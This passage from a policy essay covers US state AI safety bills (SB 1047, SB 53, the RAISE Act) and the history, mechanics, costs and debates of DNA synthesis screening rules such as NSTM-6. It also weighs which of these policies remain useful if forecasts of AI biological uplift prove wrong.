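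The bill incorporated one of the sceptics' arguments by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. This was in effect a test of marginal risk, with public information as the baseline. It would have been hard to apply in 2024, because a developer could have cited RAND's result in its defence and the attorney general could have replied that RAND had compared only 12 plans.

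OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. After winning some amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Many researchers feared that it would discourage companies from publishing model weights, because a developer might be held responsible for what other people did with an altered copy. Supporters, including Bengio, thought that anyone who spent $100 million on a model could afford to check whether it was dangerous.

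Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It kept the duty to have a safety plan and requires large developers to publish it. The plan must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way.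 The legislature passed a version that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 kept mainly the published safety plans and the reporting of incidents.

### Synthesis screening before and after the AI order

Companies were checking DNA orders long before language models could discuss biology. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, RAND, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make a working virus from synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) alone. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common standards for screening and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. The federal government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. California passed a law on its state universities'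 purchases in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

The health department then revised its guidance on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden's order. Among its reasons, it cited the spread of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory (Federal Register, 2023). The guidance was still only advice, but Biden's order turned it into a condition of funding, on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA. When the White House science office published the resulting rules in April 2024, it presented them as a way to "manage the risks of AI" (OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024)). The forecasts therefore helped to bring about a requirement that an advisory board had wanted for 18 years, though they did not produce the idea of screening.

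*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The count includes letters and press releases as well as executive orders, and three of the 18 actions came in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The paper also attributes the increase to the pandemic and worries about foreign weapons programmes, so AI can account for only part of it.

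From 26 April 2025, the 2024 framework would have required scientists with federal life-sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that stated that they followed the rules. By then Trump had rescinded the AI order, which, as Mehta and Hopkins point out, put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework, according to the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The new order's opening section is about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and the previous government's oversight of it, so almost the same screening requirement now had a justification that didn't depend on AI.

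NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the plan for stronger screening but warned that the order threatened research that protects people from pandemics. The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 with no new rules. Epstein and colleagues describe a policy gap that left some academic researchers unsure which guidelines still applied. Attaching an old, widely supported measure to a disputed AI policy probably brought in the funding requirement sooner, but it also left the measure vulnerable when the AI policy ended.

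The government has since started to factor in AI again. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that includes monitoring for dangers from AI (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). NSTM-6, the replacement for the screening framework, followed on 5 November, 15 months late.

### How the new screening policy works

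The main difference from 2024 is that someone will check the suppliers' claims. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), the government will administer screening.

1. NIST sets the standards, maintains the list of "sequences of concern" (stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins), and tests both the screening software and the suppliers.
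2. A supplier that uses verified software and follows the other rules can become a certified "Adherent Supplier". Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from one of these.
3. When an order arrives, the supplier verifies the customer's identity, and the software compares the requested sequence with the list.
4. If the software flags the order, the supplier looks into it. Under the protocol that an industry consortium adopted in 2009, a human expert reviews the match and then accepts the order, asks for further checks on the customer, or refuses it. A customer may have to explain the research and show that a real institution stands behind it.
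5. The operator of the screening software reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.
6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

Benchtop synthesizers get a similar check, because the machine must normally refuse a job until a verified screener has authorised it.

Buyers also face penalties. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

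The policy binds people who take federal research money, such as a university virologist with a government grant. The forecasts were about people who mostly lack such funding, like the novice whom Reuters or Gopal and colleagues had in mind. The policy affects such a novice only indirectly, if suppliers that have to screen orders from federally funded customers decide to screen everyone's, and NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to do this. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

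Two bipartisan bills in Congress would widen the coverage. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and check that customers are legitimate, and would have the Commerce Department draw up the list of sequences. NTI wants Congress to merge it with H.R. 10197, the House bill, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. A law would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later president could revise.

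Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory for all sellers of synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. American rules may also matter abroad, because buyers in the United States make some 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, and foreign suppliers who want their business will have to comply.

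### What screening costs, and who objects

Most of the cost of screening DNA orders is labour, because software can compare sequences cheaply but a qualified person has to investigate the matches. That labour takes up a larger share of an order's price as synthetic DNA gets cheaper, since the cost of experts isn't falling. If a supplier flags one order in 100 and spends $100 investigating each flagged order, that adds $1 to the average order, which is 1 per cent of a $100 order but 10 per cent of a $10 one. Suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening had risen markedly as a share of total costs, and that an official annotated database of sequences would be one of the best ways to reduce the cost of screening. NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for such a database, but only "subject to the availability of funding".

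Even people who like the new US rules on synthetic DNA have concerns about them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes reactions from three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but would create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary, but only one measure among many. She would like more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for the next pandemic, whatever its origin.

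Epstein and colleagues describe three views of screening among specialists. Those who think the risk is low regard compulsory screening as largely for show, since institutions with federal grants already oversee their laboratories. A middle group values it because common standards protect the industry from liability and scandal. Those who think the risk is high want sophisticated screening for everyone, because they expect AI to make dangerous biology accessible to many more people. The low-risk group's objection is much stronger against NSTM-6, which binds institutions that already have oversight, than against S. 3741, whose main purpose is to reach buyers who have none.

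Companies in this industry have mostly asked for regulation, which is unusual. A firm that screens carefully competes with firms that save money by not doing so, and a rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. Compulsory screening also favors large firms, which can spread the cost over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins consider this a real risk and suggest that a competitive market in screening services, with public standards from NIST, would let small suppliers buy screening they can't afford to build themselves.

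Support for gene synthesis screening crosses political lines. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues for covering the whole market. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials call for compulsory screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy to buy for people with a legitimate use, and would give screening lower priority if changes in technology made it less effective.

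### What would be worth keeping if the forecasts were wrong

If language models never give novices much practical help, some of these policies will have achieved very little, at least against biological and chemical weapons, while others will have been worth having anyway.

| Policy | How far it depends on the forecasts | Value if models don't help novices | Value if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments and Order 14110's reporting duty | Weakly: the danger has to be plausible | Test results that could correct the forecasts | Early warning, if someone acts on it |
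| Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models | On a separate forecast about design tools | Unchanged | Higher if chatbots help novices use such tools |
| SB 1047's limits on release | Heavily | Little against these weapons, at the price of delayed or cancelled models | Could keep a dangerous model off the market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weakly | Public knowledge of how companies judge risk | The same, and a way to hold companies to their plans |
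| Synthesis screening | Hardly at all | An obstacle for trained attackers | An obstacle for many more people |

Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of how many lives screening could save. Suppose that it prevented a fifth of the epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups would start, and that each would have killed a million people. Both of those figures are invented. At Righetti's yearly rates for such epidemics, screening would save an average of 300 lives a year without an AI coach (a rate of 0.15 per cent) and 2,000 with one (about 1 per cent). Even 300 lives a year would justify considerable paperwork, so the forecasts affect how urgent and how broad screening should be more than whether to have it.

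The same reasoning supports spending on outbreak response. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) places screening in a larger plan that also covers disease monitoring, tracing the source of an attack, and emergency response. Much of this would also help against natural epidemics, which are certain to happen.

The case for limits on release depends much more on the forecasts being right. If a developer holds back a model for six months because it can't rule out a danger, and the model would have given attackers no help, its users lose six months of benefits and nobody is any safer from a biological attack. SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks, so it might have been useful even if the biological forecasts were wrong. As a policy on biological weapons, though, it made sense only if those forecasts were at least fairly likely to be right, and the trials published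 by September 2024 had left that open. A governor who saw a 20 per cent chance that they were right might reasonably have signed the bill.

Reporting rules are most valuable while people are unsure how much uplift models give, because that is when the reports add the most information. The federal government ended its reporting requirement in January 2025, four months before Anthropic said it could no longer be confident that a new model was below the company's threshold. Companies still published a good deal about their tests, but they chose what to include.

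The federal screening requirement that was supposed to be ready for the danger was missing throughout the period when Amodei expected it to emerge. The 2024 framework would have started three months before that period began. Its replacement appeared three months after the period ended and will not be fully in force until October 2027.
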